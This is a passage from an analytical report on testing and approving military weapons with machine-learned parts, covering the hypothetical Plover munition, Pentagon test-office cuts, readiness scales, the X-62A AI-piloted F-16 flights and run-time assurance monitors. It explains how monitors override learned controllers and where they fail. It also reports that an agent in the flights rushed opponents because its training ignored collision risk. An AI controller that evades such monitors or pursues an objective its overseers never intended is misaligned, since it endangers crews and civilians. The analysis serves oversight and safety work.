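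Stress testing is the most convincing reply for a weapon like the Plover. Suppose heavy snow occurs on one flight in 50, and the Plover dives at the wrong vehicle on half of those flights. Its overall failure rate is then 1%, and testers who fly in randomly chosen conditions need 299 flights for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If they fly only in heavy snow, five flights give them a 97% chance. Stress tests find faults in few flights, which is usually more useful than estimating the average failure rate. But somebody must first suspect that snow is a problem, and if the Plover passes, that doesn't establish its failure rate in real use.

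Simulation can supply millions of flights, but the live flights used to validate the simulator limit what those millions can prove. Forty flawless live flights are consistent with a true success rate as low as 93%, so they cannot by themselves confirm a simulated rate of 99.9%. Comparing scores, positions and images between simulated and live flights helps, because each live flight then yields thousands of measurements instead of one. But this comparison cannot rule out a cause of failure that the simulator's builders never thought of.

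The army can also reduce testing by approving the Plover for fewer conditions. If it limits the weapon to two kinds of terrain and two kinds of weather, and keeps all three countermeasures, 12 combinations remain. At 29 flights per combination, the plan shrinks from 1,740 flights to 348. The army can't drop any countermeasures, because the enemy chooses those. Narrowing the envelope is an honest way to save money, but it protects people only if something, such as the thermometer interlock, keeps the weapon inside it.

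A programme that used all four approaches could plausibly defend a claim of 99% reliability in a narrow range of conditions. It still could not support a claim of one failure in a million for a learned classifier facing an enemy who adapts. Whether 99% is enough depends on the consequences of failure. If the remaining 1% were all wrong dives, an army that launched 10,000 Plovers should expect about 100 wrong dives.

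### Few results are public

Very few results from operational tests of weapons with learned components are public. The manual contains no worked example. DOT&E's 2025 report mostly covers conventional equipment such as trucks, helicopters, radars and missiles, along with military software and a few newer projects. It probably has no figure for how often an American target recogniser mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank in a realistic trial.

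Secrecy explains part of this, and the manual is only two years old. Another reason is that the Pentagon now buys many new weapons through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototyping and fielding. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. A cheap munition like the Plover would very likely take the fast route. The manual would still apply to it, but if the Plover was not on the oversight list, DOT&E would not review or approve its test plan.

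### The test office since the cuts of 2025

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after weapons had failed in combat and in tests, and made it independent of the armed services. The services run the trials, while DOT&E approves the plans and independently assesses the results. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end its contractor support.

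According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. A defence official gave DefenseScoop a lower count of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. On any of these figures, the office lost well over half of its civilian posts.

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant, non-essential functions that were not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. According to Military Times, he explained the wider policy in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delay also has drawbacks, but any fault that testing misses becomes an operational risk once a unit receives the weapon.

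Albon (2025) reports another possible motive in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*. Unnamed sources told her that the cuts were at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the proposed American missile shield. Nobody has confirmed this publicly.

The most careful criticism comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months after work stopped on a support contract. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which is needed to judge a test with jamming. The staff have an interest in a larger office, but they are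 also best placed to know its workload. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm a case in which this had happened.

Former officials told Defense One that the staff cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without making weapons less safe (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). That is plausible for a truck, whose makers and users know well what can go wrong. It is less reassuring for a learned target recogniser, because the army's own testers may have little experience with such systems and a second opinion is worth more.

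The office has since recovered a little, to 45 authorised civilian posts by January 2026, according to GAO's tables. The land warfare area, which would probably handle the Plover, went from 19 posts to 4 and then up to 5. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged or ended, but DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight.

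Amy Henninger became director of DOT&E on 23 March 2026, according to the office's *Directors, Past & Present*. Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reported that as the nominee she wanted "automation everywhere", though not at the expense of live testing. Automation can help a small office check a classifier against 20,000 pictures, but it is much less help in deciding whether those are the right pictures to use.

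Congress has opposed the cuts, so far with little effect. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), two members of Congress argue that the Pentagon is not meeting that requirement and ask for the cuts to be reversed. By May 2026 the office had also failed to deliver a report Congress had requested on the effects of the reorganisation.

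Outsiders can now see less of the office's work because it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable for detailed vulnerabilities, but these were the unclassified versions. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says the removal appears to break federal law and has put copies online.

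Manual 5000.101 may also change, since DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its test policies and manuals. DOT&E's directorate for emerging technologies will not contribute to the overhaul because the reorganisation closed it. The directorate had sponsored research on testing AI systems, including Freeman and Kerr (2024), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*.

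## Readiness levels for AI components

Officials who approve weapons programmes need a short summary of the evidence. For new technology, the most common summary is the technology readiness level, a number from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principle) to 9 (the finished system has worked on real missions). According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974, with seven levels, and the Pentagon introduced formal assessments in the 1990s. The scale suits a radio or an engine fairly well, but it can mislead officials about a learned component because the number does not show the environments in which the component worked.

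### What the levels require

At level 3, the Plover's makers might have a classifier that separates tanks from tractors in stored pictures. At level 4, the camera, classifier and computer work together on a laboratory bench, and at level 5 they work together in a simulated version of the field. The upper levels require the evidence below, which GAO lists separately for hardware and software.

| Level | What the developers have done | Evidence for hardware | Evidence for software |
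|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | Laboratory results from a near-final prototype, with an account of how the test differed from real use | Similar results for a near-final software package, including its interfaces |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment | Test results from that environment, the problems found and plans to solve them | Measurements of critical properties against the requirements in that environment |
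| 8 | Finished the system and qualified it by test | Results from the final configuration across the expected range of conditions | Published documentation, an update schedule and measurements of spare computing resources |
| 9 | Used the finished system successfully on missions | Operational test reports | Configuration records that confirm success in operation |

The Pentagon's definitions in DoD (2010) describe levels 6 and 7 as major steps up. Level 6 allows a simulated setting, while level 7 requires a real one, such as an aircraft in flight. A "relevant" environment contains the features of the real one that the assessors consider risky, so it may leave out hazards they didn't think of, such as trees.

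The software evidence listed for level 8 does not suit a classifier well. It consists of documents and computing reserves, without the results across the expected range of conditions that the hardware column includes. An assessor who treated the Plover's classifier as ordinary software could tick off every item in the software column without seeing a picture taken in snow. A careful assessor would ask for more evidence, because the definition of level 8 still requires a technology to work under expected conditions and GAO lets organisations adapt the lists.

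In a formal assessment, a team first identifies the critical technologies, which are those that the system needs to meet its requirements and that are new or used in a new way. The team then reviews the evidence and gives each one a level. GAO advises programmes to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before they begin product development. If a technology falls short, the programme can use a more mature alternative, change the requirements or keep working on it. A group of technologies has the level of its least mature member, so a Plover with a level 9 airframe and a level 5 classifier is at level 5.

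### From the desert to the forest

Suppose the army trains a version of the Plover on desert pictures and uses it for a year in one desert campaign. It flies 400 missions, attacks a civilian truck once and otherwise hits tanks. The classifier has now worked in its final form on real missions, as level 9 requires. The army then sends the same Plovers to a forest. Nobody has tested the classifier there, but the programme still lists it at level 9.

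Some invented numbers show how much could change. In the desert, a search box holds 6 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, and the classifier passes 90% of the tanks and 0.2% of the civilian vehicles. If the Plover is equally likely to dive at any vehicle that passes, about one dive in 270 is at a civilian vehicle. In the forest, the box holds 6 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, many of them logging trucks. Branches hide parts of the tanks, so the classifier passes only half of the tanks, and it passes 4% of the civilian vehicles. On average, 3 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles pass, so more than half of the dives are at civilian vehicles.

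GAO's guide warns in a footnote that a technology mature in one environment may be less mature in another, and that a programme must re-evaluate how it plans to use the technology when the environment changes. A new operating environment can also put a technology back on the critical list. But both points come up during an assessment, and somebody has to order one. The guide says programmes may assess weapons already in service when they upgrade or replace them. Moving 200 Plovers to another continent is not an upgrade or a replacement, so the army could easily move them without an assessment.

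The move would matter less for the airframe, because engineers know how damp air and low cloud affect a small aircraft and can calculate much of the difference before it flies. They have no comparable way to calculate how a classifier will label a logging truck under pine branches.

A network retrained on forest pictures has never flown a mission, so its readiness level should drop, although officials are used to seeing levels rise. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adapts the scale to this kind of development. It adds reviews at each level and a "TRL Card" that accompanies the model, and it lets a component return to an earlier level.

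### A framework with five gates

In June 2025 a US Air Force test pilot and an academic at the National Intelligence University proposed a fuller replacement in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025). It keeps the stages but adds five criteria that a military AI system should meet before deployment. One of the paper's examples closely matches the Plover. A drone whose vision system was trained only on summer pictures would get a low data rating for winter operations, which would push the programme to collect winter pictures.

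| Criterion | Question | Possible evidence | What it might reveal about the Plover in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system stay within its commanders' intent and rules? | Attempts to provoke forbidden actions | It dives at a vehicle in a no-strike zone |
| Justified confidence | Do tests give good reason to trust it? | Error rates and stress tests in varied conditions | It has no forest flights |
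| Governance | Does somebody control it throughout its life? | Audits, version records, monitoring, a way to switch it off | Nobody has to reassess it after a move |
| Data readiness | Do the data match the mission? | Coverage of terrain, season and enemy tactics | It has no forest pictures |
| Human readiness | Can crews and commanders use it properly? | Qualified operators, results of exercises | Its crews have practised only over open ground |

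The framework has no numerical scale. A system is ready when it "scores satisfactorily on all five dimensions", and each organisation would have to decide what is satisfactory. For alignment, Browne and Bailey suggest that a system passes if extensive tests show no breach of set limits. For confidence, they ask whether a 5% error rate is tolerable for the task. They point out that the answer may differ between a lethal weapon and a program that only makes recommendations, but don't give an answer for either.

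The gates also allow exceptions. In an urgent case, commanders could deploy a system that only partly met a criterion, provided they knew about the shortfall and took steps to reduce the risk. Low alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment altogether, but the framework does not specify when. Under the framework, the person approving deployment would at least know about a gap such as a missing set of forest pictures.

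The human criterion covers what a technical level leaves out, such as whether a crew can abort in time. Over the desert, a Plover operator may have ten seconds to see that a supposed tank is a truck, while in a forest the vehicle may be visible for only three. A crew that did well in desert exercises has therefore not shown that it can abort in time under trees. Separate nine-level scales for human readiness exist, and some proposals would require a system to pass both a technical and a human check at every stage, which would prevent a programme from postponing crew training until the end. Browne and Bailey concede that full human readiness often comes late, because crews need the real weapon or a good simulator to practise on.

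Browne and Bailey make a reasonable argument from existing tools that their framework is feasible, though they claim in the abstract to demonstrate it. The Pentagon has test infrastructure for AI, engineers can measure the variety in a data set, and the armed forces already certify pilots on new aircraft, so a programme could gather the evidence. Browne and Bailey did not score a real system, check whether two teams would give it the same ratings, or find out whether systems with better ratings fail less often. The pilot programmes they recommend could show within a year or so whether a real system can be scored and whether two teams would agree on its ratings.

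An earlier version, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), went slightly further by applying AI readiness levels to hypothetical systems. It found that systems with high technology readiness levels often fell short on the AI criteria. This illustrates the argument, but whoever invents a hypothetical system also chooses its weaknesses, as with the Plover.

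*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) combines three earlier frameworks into a newer, nine-level scale that deals more directly with the move to the forest. A serious gap in one area, such as data quality, caps the level of the whole system. If developers claim more than their evidence covers, the system gets only the level that the evidence supports for the broad claim. A system might earn a 9 for "recognises tanks in open desert" but would get a much lower level for "recognises tanks". Level 9 also requires monitoring for drift and a defined process for retraining or feedback.

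But their method lowers the cap only when there is explicit evidence of a gap. If the Plover's makers never mention forest pictures, the data cap stays where it is, and the rule about broad claims has to catch the problem. Vasquez and colleagues wanted a panel of language models to assign levels from written descriptions, and they tested it on graduate theses. A reviewer of weapons should instead treat missing evidence as a gap until the makers supply it.

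### What the Pentagon's software rules cover

Even a good readiness scale has no effect unless procurement rules require programmes to use it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The pathway replaces one large delivery with frequent small releases. It has a branch for software embedded in weapons, so it could plausibly cover the Plover's classifier.

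The analysis, published in June 2026, used policy scenario analysis, which applies real rules to an invented case to find what the rules fail to cover. The main case was a program that combines camera, radar and intelligence data to recommend targets to a human operator. A conventional flight planner was taken through the same steps for comparison, to show whether any failure of the rules had something to do with AI or came from the pathway in general.

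Lugo and Davis listed 20 policy and guidance documents and rated the guidance on each of five parts of the planning phase as explicit, partial or absent.

| Part of planning | Rating for the targeting program | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content on the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific guidance is in supplementary documents |
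| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Life-cycle management | Partial | No standard triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No fixed review to check that an operator can step in |

The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner in all five parts, which suggests that the gaps come from AI. The explicit rating for testing is generous, because the core documents require a test strategy but are less specific about acceptance rules for AI, such as criteria for performance that varies from run to run, a description of the operating envelope, and tests in changed conditions. Those details come from separate guidance by the Pentagon's AI office. A programme team unaware of this guidance could follow the core rules, test the classifier like a flight planner and accept it on one average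 score.

Lugo and Davis also warn that teams may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. The Plover's team, for example, might put a network retrained for the forest in the same monthly release as a new map display, with the same checks for both.

One analyst, the co-author with experience of defence buying, rated the documents, and nobody else rated them independently. The study covers only planning, so it cannot show what programmes do later. It also leaves out Manual 5000.101, so the testing gap may be narrower than the study suggests, although that manual sets no pass mark either.

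Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with a required annex on training data and written triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval. The triggers are probably the most valuable part, because without them programme staff have to notice that the old approval is out of date.

### One number or a longer argument

A single score doesn't show why a weapon received it. Two weapons may both be at level 5, one because its data lacks pictures of forests and the other because its crews are untrained, so they need different work. GAO says an assessment is "more than just a single number" and wants the report to include the evidence and any dissenting views. Its experts disagreed about calculators that turn answers to a list of questions into a level. Supporters liked having the same questions for every project, while critics feared that assessors would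 tick boxes without thinking.

Officials still need a short summary of readiness, because someone who oversees 50 programmes cannot read 50 sets of test reports before each meeting. Without a common measure, the programme with the best presenter has an advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for uniform AI evaluations across the Pentagon, which it says lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks. Shared benchmarks would make programmes easier to compare, as long as developers could not tune their systems to them.

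Officials need a summary to compare systems, but the readiness level is a poor one. A classifier rated level 9 in the desert and one rated level 7 after tests in a forest are not really comparable, and an official who picks the level 9 classifier for a forest war has picked the wrong weapon. Two or three sentences giving the result and its conditions would be almost as quick to read, and an assurance case could contain the full reasoning.

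### The parts of a usable threshold

A threshold for the desert Plover might require that it dive at something other than a tank on fewer than 1 search flight in 100, with 95% confidence. This would apply over open desert in dry daylight, with visibility above 3 km, no more than 10 civilian vehicles in the box, and no decoys or jamming. The result would be valid for version 7 of the classifier until 30 June 2027. It would lapse earlier if the makers retrain the classifier, the army changes the camera, or crews report four wrong dives in any 100 flights.

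The *metric* here is wrong dives per flight. Accuracy on stored pictures would be easier to measure, but it hardly fell in the earlier snow example. A Plover that never dived would pass on wrong dives alone, so the army also needs a threshold for the share of tanks the Plover finds.

Somebody has to choose the value of the risk threshold and justify it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces accepted risk thresholds for defence systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, and observes that governments have not agreed on any for AI. The army could still set a threshold of 1 in 100 for one weapon in one desert before testing starts.

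The *confidence level* determines how much testing the claim needs, in this case 299 flights without a wrong dive. It is unrelated to the classifier's own score. Browne and Bailey suggest that engineers might mathematically prove a rule such as "will not fire unless target is classified as hostile with >99% confidence". Even if they proved that the Plover always obeys this rule, it could still attack a logging truck that the classifier had wrongly classified as hostile with a score of 0.995.

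A readiness level leaves out the *envelope*. Once the envelope is written down, a commander in the forest can see that the threshold does not apply there. The envelope should also include the limit on civilian vehicles, because their number affects the rate of wrong dives.

An *expiry date* is needed because an AI system that was ready at deployment can later become "un-ready", as Browne and Bailey put it. It guards against slow changes that nobody has noticed, such as a change in the enemy's paint.

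The rule about four wrong dives is a weak backstop. If the true rate of wrong dives is 1%, the rule would end the approval by mistake in fewer than 2% of 100-flight periods. If the rate rises to 4%, the rule has only about a 57% chance of ending the approval in the next 100 flights, and only after four wrong dives have happened. It also relies on crews finding out what they hit, which may be impossible behind enemy lines.

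## X-62A: machine-learned pilots tested in a real fighter

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used machine-learned software to fly a fighter jet, first against simulated opponents and finally in mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. The software is now out of date, but few military programmes have shown so publicly how a learned component gets from a simulator into a real aircraft. The flights are good evidence that engineers can keep such software above a minimum altitude and away from other aircraft. They provide very little evidence about target recognition, because the software did not have to identify its opponents.

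### From a simulator to an F-16

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s in August 2020, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. An agent here is a program that reads data such as the aircraft's position and speed and outputs flight commands many times a second.

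The next step was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In early December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own software on it. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more according to the programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron. The decision was probably reasonable, though skipping a test stage is usually a bad sign. A small aircraft would not have flown much like an F-16 and would have had no seat for a safety pilot.

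In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the official account from Edwards Air Force Base, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

### What the published figures cover

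| Question | Published answer | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Test flights | 21, from December 2022 to September 2023 | How many were dogfights |
| Software changes | More than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software | How many corrected unsafe behaviour |
| Rule violations | No figure, though one developer aimed for "near-zero" | Any count |
| Takeovers by safety pilots | None during the dogfights | Any count for the other flights |

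The official claim about takeovers covers only the dogfights. Josh Wallin, who wrote CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), said at an April 2025 event for the report that test pilots shut the software off right at the start when it first flew in a real aircraft. They did so because of the same novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*). Both accounts can be true, but Wallin was speaking second-hand and gave no number, so outsiders can't tell how often the pilots took over.

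Even 21 flights without a takeover would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 87% of flights go without one, and the software kept changing. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the Pentagon did not disclose who won the dogfights. The number of rule violations is also missing, and it matters much more for safety.

### Widening the limits in steps

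According to *Autonomy for the World*, a partly promotional account by Shield AI, a participant, the company tests its agents first in detailed simulations, then connected to real aircraft hardware, and finally in supervised flight. The agents train in millions of simulated dogfights a day, learning by trial and error, which the Pentagon's 2024 test manual excludes for now.

To qualify for live flight, an agent was expected to score a kill in more than 90% of the fights it began on the attack and be killed in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. Unlike the directive and the test manual, these criteria contain numbers, but they measure how well the agent fights rather than how safely it flies. Separate safety limits required the crews to break off if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

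The manoeuvres against the crewed F-16 also became harder in steps. The X-62A first defended, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes. This order makes sense because when the X-62A defends, the human pilot chasing it largely controls the distance between them, and when it attacks, the agent does. In a nose-to-nose pass, neither side has much time to correct a mistake.

Engineers addressed pilots' complaints by updating the control laws overnight and flying them the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's "safety trip system" with letting teams fly updated agents within hours without airworthiness or safety issues.

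Quick retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests, as it does for the Plover's classifier. The agent that attacked on Wednesday differed slightly from the one that had defended well on Tuesday. Neither Kohler nor Shield AI says how many of the easier manoeuvres the teams repeated after each change. The safety of the method therefore depended mostly on the altitude and distance limits, the trip system and the pilots, which stayed the same overnight.

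### How the aircraft differed from the simulator

Hefron reported no major issues from the first flights but mentioned "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. DARPA did not list the differences. Shield AI gives one example from its own early flights, in which the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. The test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

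This probably came from the agent's training and had little to do with aerodynamics. The designers had left out the danger of a collision, which any pilot cares about. A simulated collision hurts nobody, and an agent that won 95% of its fights by rushing at its opponent would have met the 90% criterion. The pilots noticed the omission early, but more accurate simulated physics would not have revealed it.

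The tests did not cover other differences between simulation and war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A tests had no real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The agents did not have to find their opponent on a noisy radar or deal with an enemy's decoys, because the crew of the other F-16 were colleagues.

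### Run-time assurance, step by step

A safety pilot is a slow and expensive safeguard. With run-time assurance, a separate monitor does part of that job automatically. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the method, which works like this in a fighter:

1. The learned controller reads the aircraft's state (its position, speed, angle and so on) and outputs a command, such as "keep diving".
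2. The monitor predicts the state the aircraft would be in a moment later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether a simpler, trusted backup controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over, or a filter replaces the command with the closest safe one.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching version as a formula. In words, it is:

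command flown = the learned controller's command, if the predicted next state is in S
command flown = the backup's command, otherwise

Everything depends on how engineers define S, the set of safe states. It is not enough for S to contain the states in which the aircraft is within its limits at that moment. Hobbs and Mote's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The condition for safety is that from every state in S, the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. If φ(t, x) is the state that the aircraft reaches after the backup has flown it for time t from state x, and A is the set of states within the limits, then

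S = all states x for which φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0.

Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it takes over again as soon as the danger passes, it and the backup may keep swapping control every fraction of a second. A latched system avoids this by leaving the backup in charge until the aircraft meets a set condition, such as having a clear path ahead.

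Because the monitor does not depend on how the learned controller works, engineers don't have to verify the monitor and backup again after each retraining, which is a large advantage for software that changes overnight. They do have to verify the backup once. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking the backup's behaviour during operation instead. It presents a case in which this provably prevents collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes output unsafe commands. Such a proof depends on how accurately the aircraft is modelled.

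### An altitude floor in numbers

Suppose the limit is 10,000 feet and the aircraft is descending at 400 feet per second. The backup takes half a second to respond and then pulls up with a constant upward acceleration of 50 feet per second squared. If v is the rate of descent, d the delay and a the acceleration, the aircraft loses this much height before it levels off:

v × d + v² / (2a) = 400 × 0.5 + 400² / 100 = 200 + 1,600 = 1,800 feet

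At this rate of descent, S therefore ends at 11,800 feet, not 10,000. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, so the aircraft falls 40 feet between checks. At 11,900 feet the learned controller commands a further dive. The predicted next altitude is 11,860 feet, still inside S, so the monitor allows the command. Two checks later the aircraft is at 11,820 feet and the predicted altitude is 11,780, outside S, so the backup takes over. The aircraft levels off at 10,020 feet.

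If the monitor handed control to the backup at 10,100 feet, 100 feet above the 10,000-foot floor, the aircraft would bottom out at 8,300 feet. The height needed to recover also grows quickly with speed. At 800 feet per second the backup needs 6,800 feet, so it would have to take over near 16,800 feet.

The calculation is wrong if the monitor's model of the aircraft is wrong. If the aircraft is heavier than modelled and can accelerate upwards at only 40 feet per second squared, it needs 2,200 feet to stop descending. A takeover at 11,820 feet would then end at 9,620 feet, below the floor, even though the monitor and the backup both ran as designed.

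A safety margin would help, but large margins cause false alarms. The US Air Force learned this with a system that stops F-16s from hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. But one pilot in a study of the system indicated that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and considered a takeover justified only if less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. In the altitude example, that would rule out any takeover above 12,400 feet.

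### Where a monitor has nothing to measure

The altitude monitor works because an altimeter measures altitude independently of the learned controller, so the monitor can be right when the controller is wrong. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is a tank, let alone whether attacking it is lawful. The Plover already has a good backup, since it can climb away during almost all of its dive, but it has no reliable signal for when to do so.

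A second recogniser could supply that signal only if it did not share the classifier's errors. But the Plover's box rule is a decent monitor because satellite navigation can measure the aircraft's position.

The ACE team also tested its agents against what the Pentagon called ethical requirements. DefenseScoop lists these as combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. A computer can check zones and lines of fire from positions and angles, but those checks do not establish that the aircraft ahead is an enemy.

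Researchers are extending monitors to check mission requirements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly protect the vehicle, for instance from collisions. Its framework checks whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget after carrying out a command. A similar monitor on a Plover could block a dive that ends in a no-strike zone, or a search leg that leaves too little battery to return.

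### Uncrewed fighters in 2025 and 2026

The X-62A has since gained a real sensor. Kohler (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026. A parallel test tried improved safety rules that keep an aircraft within limits set by its users, and the school plans to add a radar. This partly answers the complaint about missing sensors, but intercepting a target is still easier than deciding whether an aircraft should be targeted. Lockheed Martin has also tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, again with pilots aboard who could disengage it (The Aviationist, 2026).

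The Air Force's newer test aircraft have no seat for such a pilot. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said ACE's successes contributed to his decision to proceed with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A had begun flight tests by the end of October (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). The Air Force paired the Anduril jet with software from Shield AI, one of the companies that had flown on the X-62A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

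On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May after a software fix and a joint review with the Air Force.

The fault was in the autopilot, the kind of conventional software that engineers would like to treat as the trusted layer, rather than in a learned pilot. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, whereas the new one, built for hard manoeuvres, had flown only about 43. A backup earns trust through its own record, and the new autopilot's record was short. The new autopilot also contains the limits that protect the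 aircraft from excessive commands, so a wrong value for the aircraft's weight can undermine those limits as well as the flight control, much as in the altitude example.

The Air Force awarded contracts for both jets in June, within about six weeks of the return to flight. In July a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). The YFQ-42A's first missile shot followed in November. The Air Force again went in steps, first having the YFQ-42A carry inert missiles without launching them so that testers could check its handling, its data link to the weapon and whether it carried out operator commands precisely (Rogoway, 2026, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). These are sensible checks of the aircraft and the link, but a shot at a simulated target cannot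 show whether the system would identify a real one correctly.

Operational testers got involved early, watching a July exercise in Nevada in which crews refuelled, armed and relaunched YFQ-44As and flew simulated scenarios, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The testers' commander said such exercises could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". Early data from ordinary crews is valuable, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the later trials.

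Officials insist that a human operator will still decide on every use of weapons. Kendall said in December 2023 that people could supervise the AI in a dogfight, where tenths of a second matter, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". A long-range missile shot usually leaves more time for a decision, so the officials' promise is more believable there than in a close fight.

### A similar ladder for spacecraft

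*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a fuller version of the build-up method. A controller moves from simple simulations to detailed ones, then to the spacecraft's real processor, real control hardware, robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion, and finally orbit. At each stage, the controller's commands change the simulated or real vehicle, and the result feeds into the controller's next decision. Replaying recorded data, as many older tests do, would not show how one bad decision leads to the next.

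The team tried most of this on a small satellite with a neural network that chose where to point a sensor. The sensor had to follow a set direction but stay at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before launch, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the processor and eight with the control hardware. In the processor tests, they found that the network sent new commands before the satellite had settled from the last one, and that the software made an error in calculating its pointing commands.

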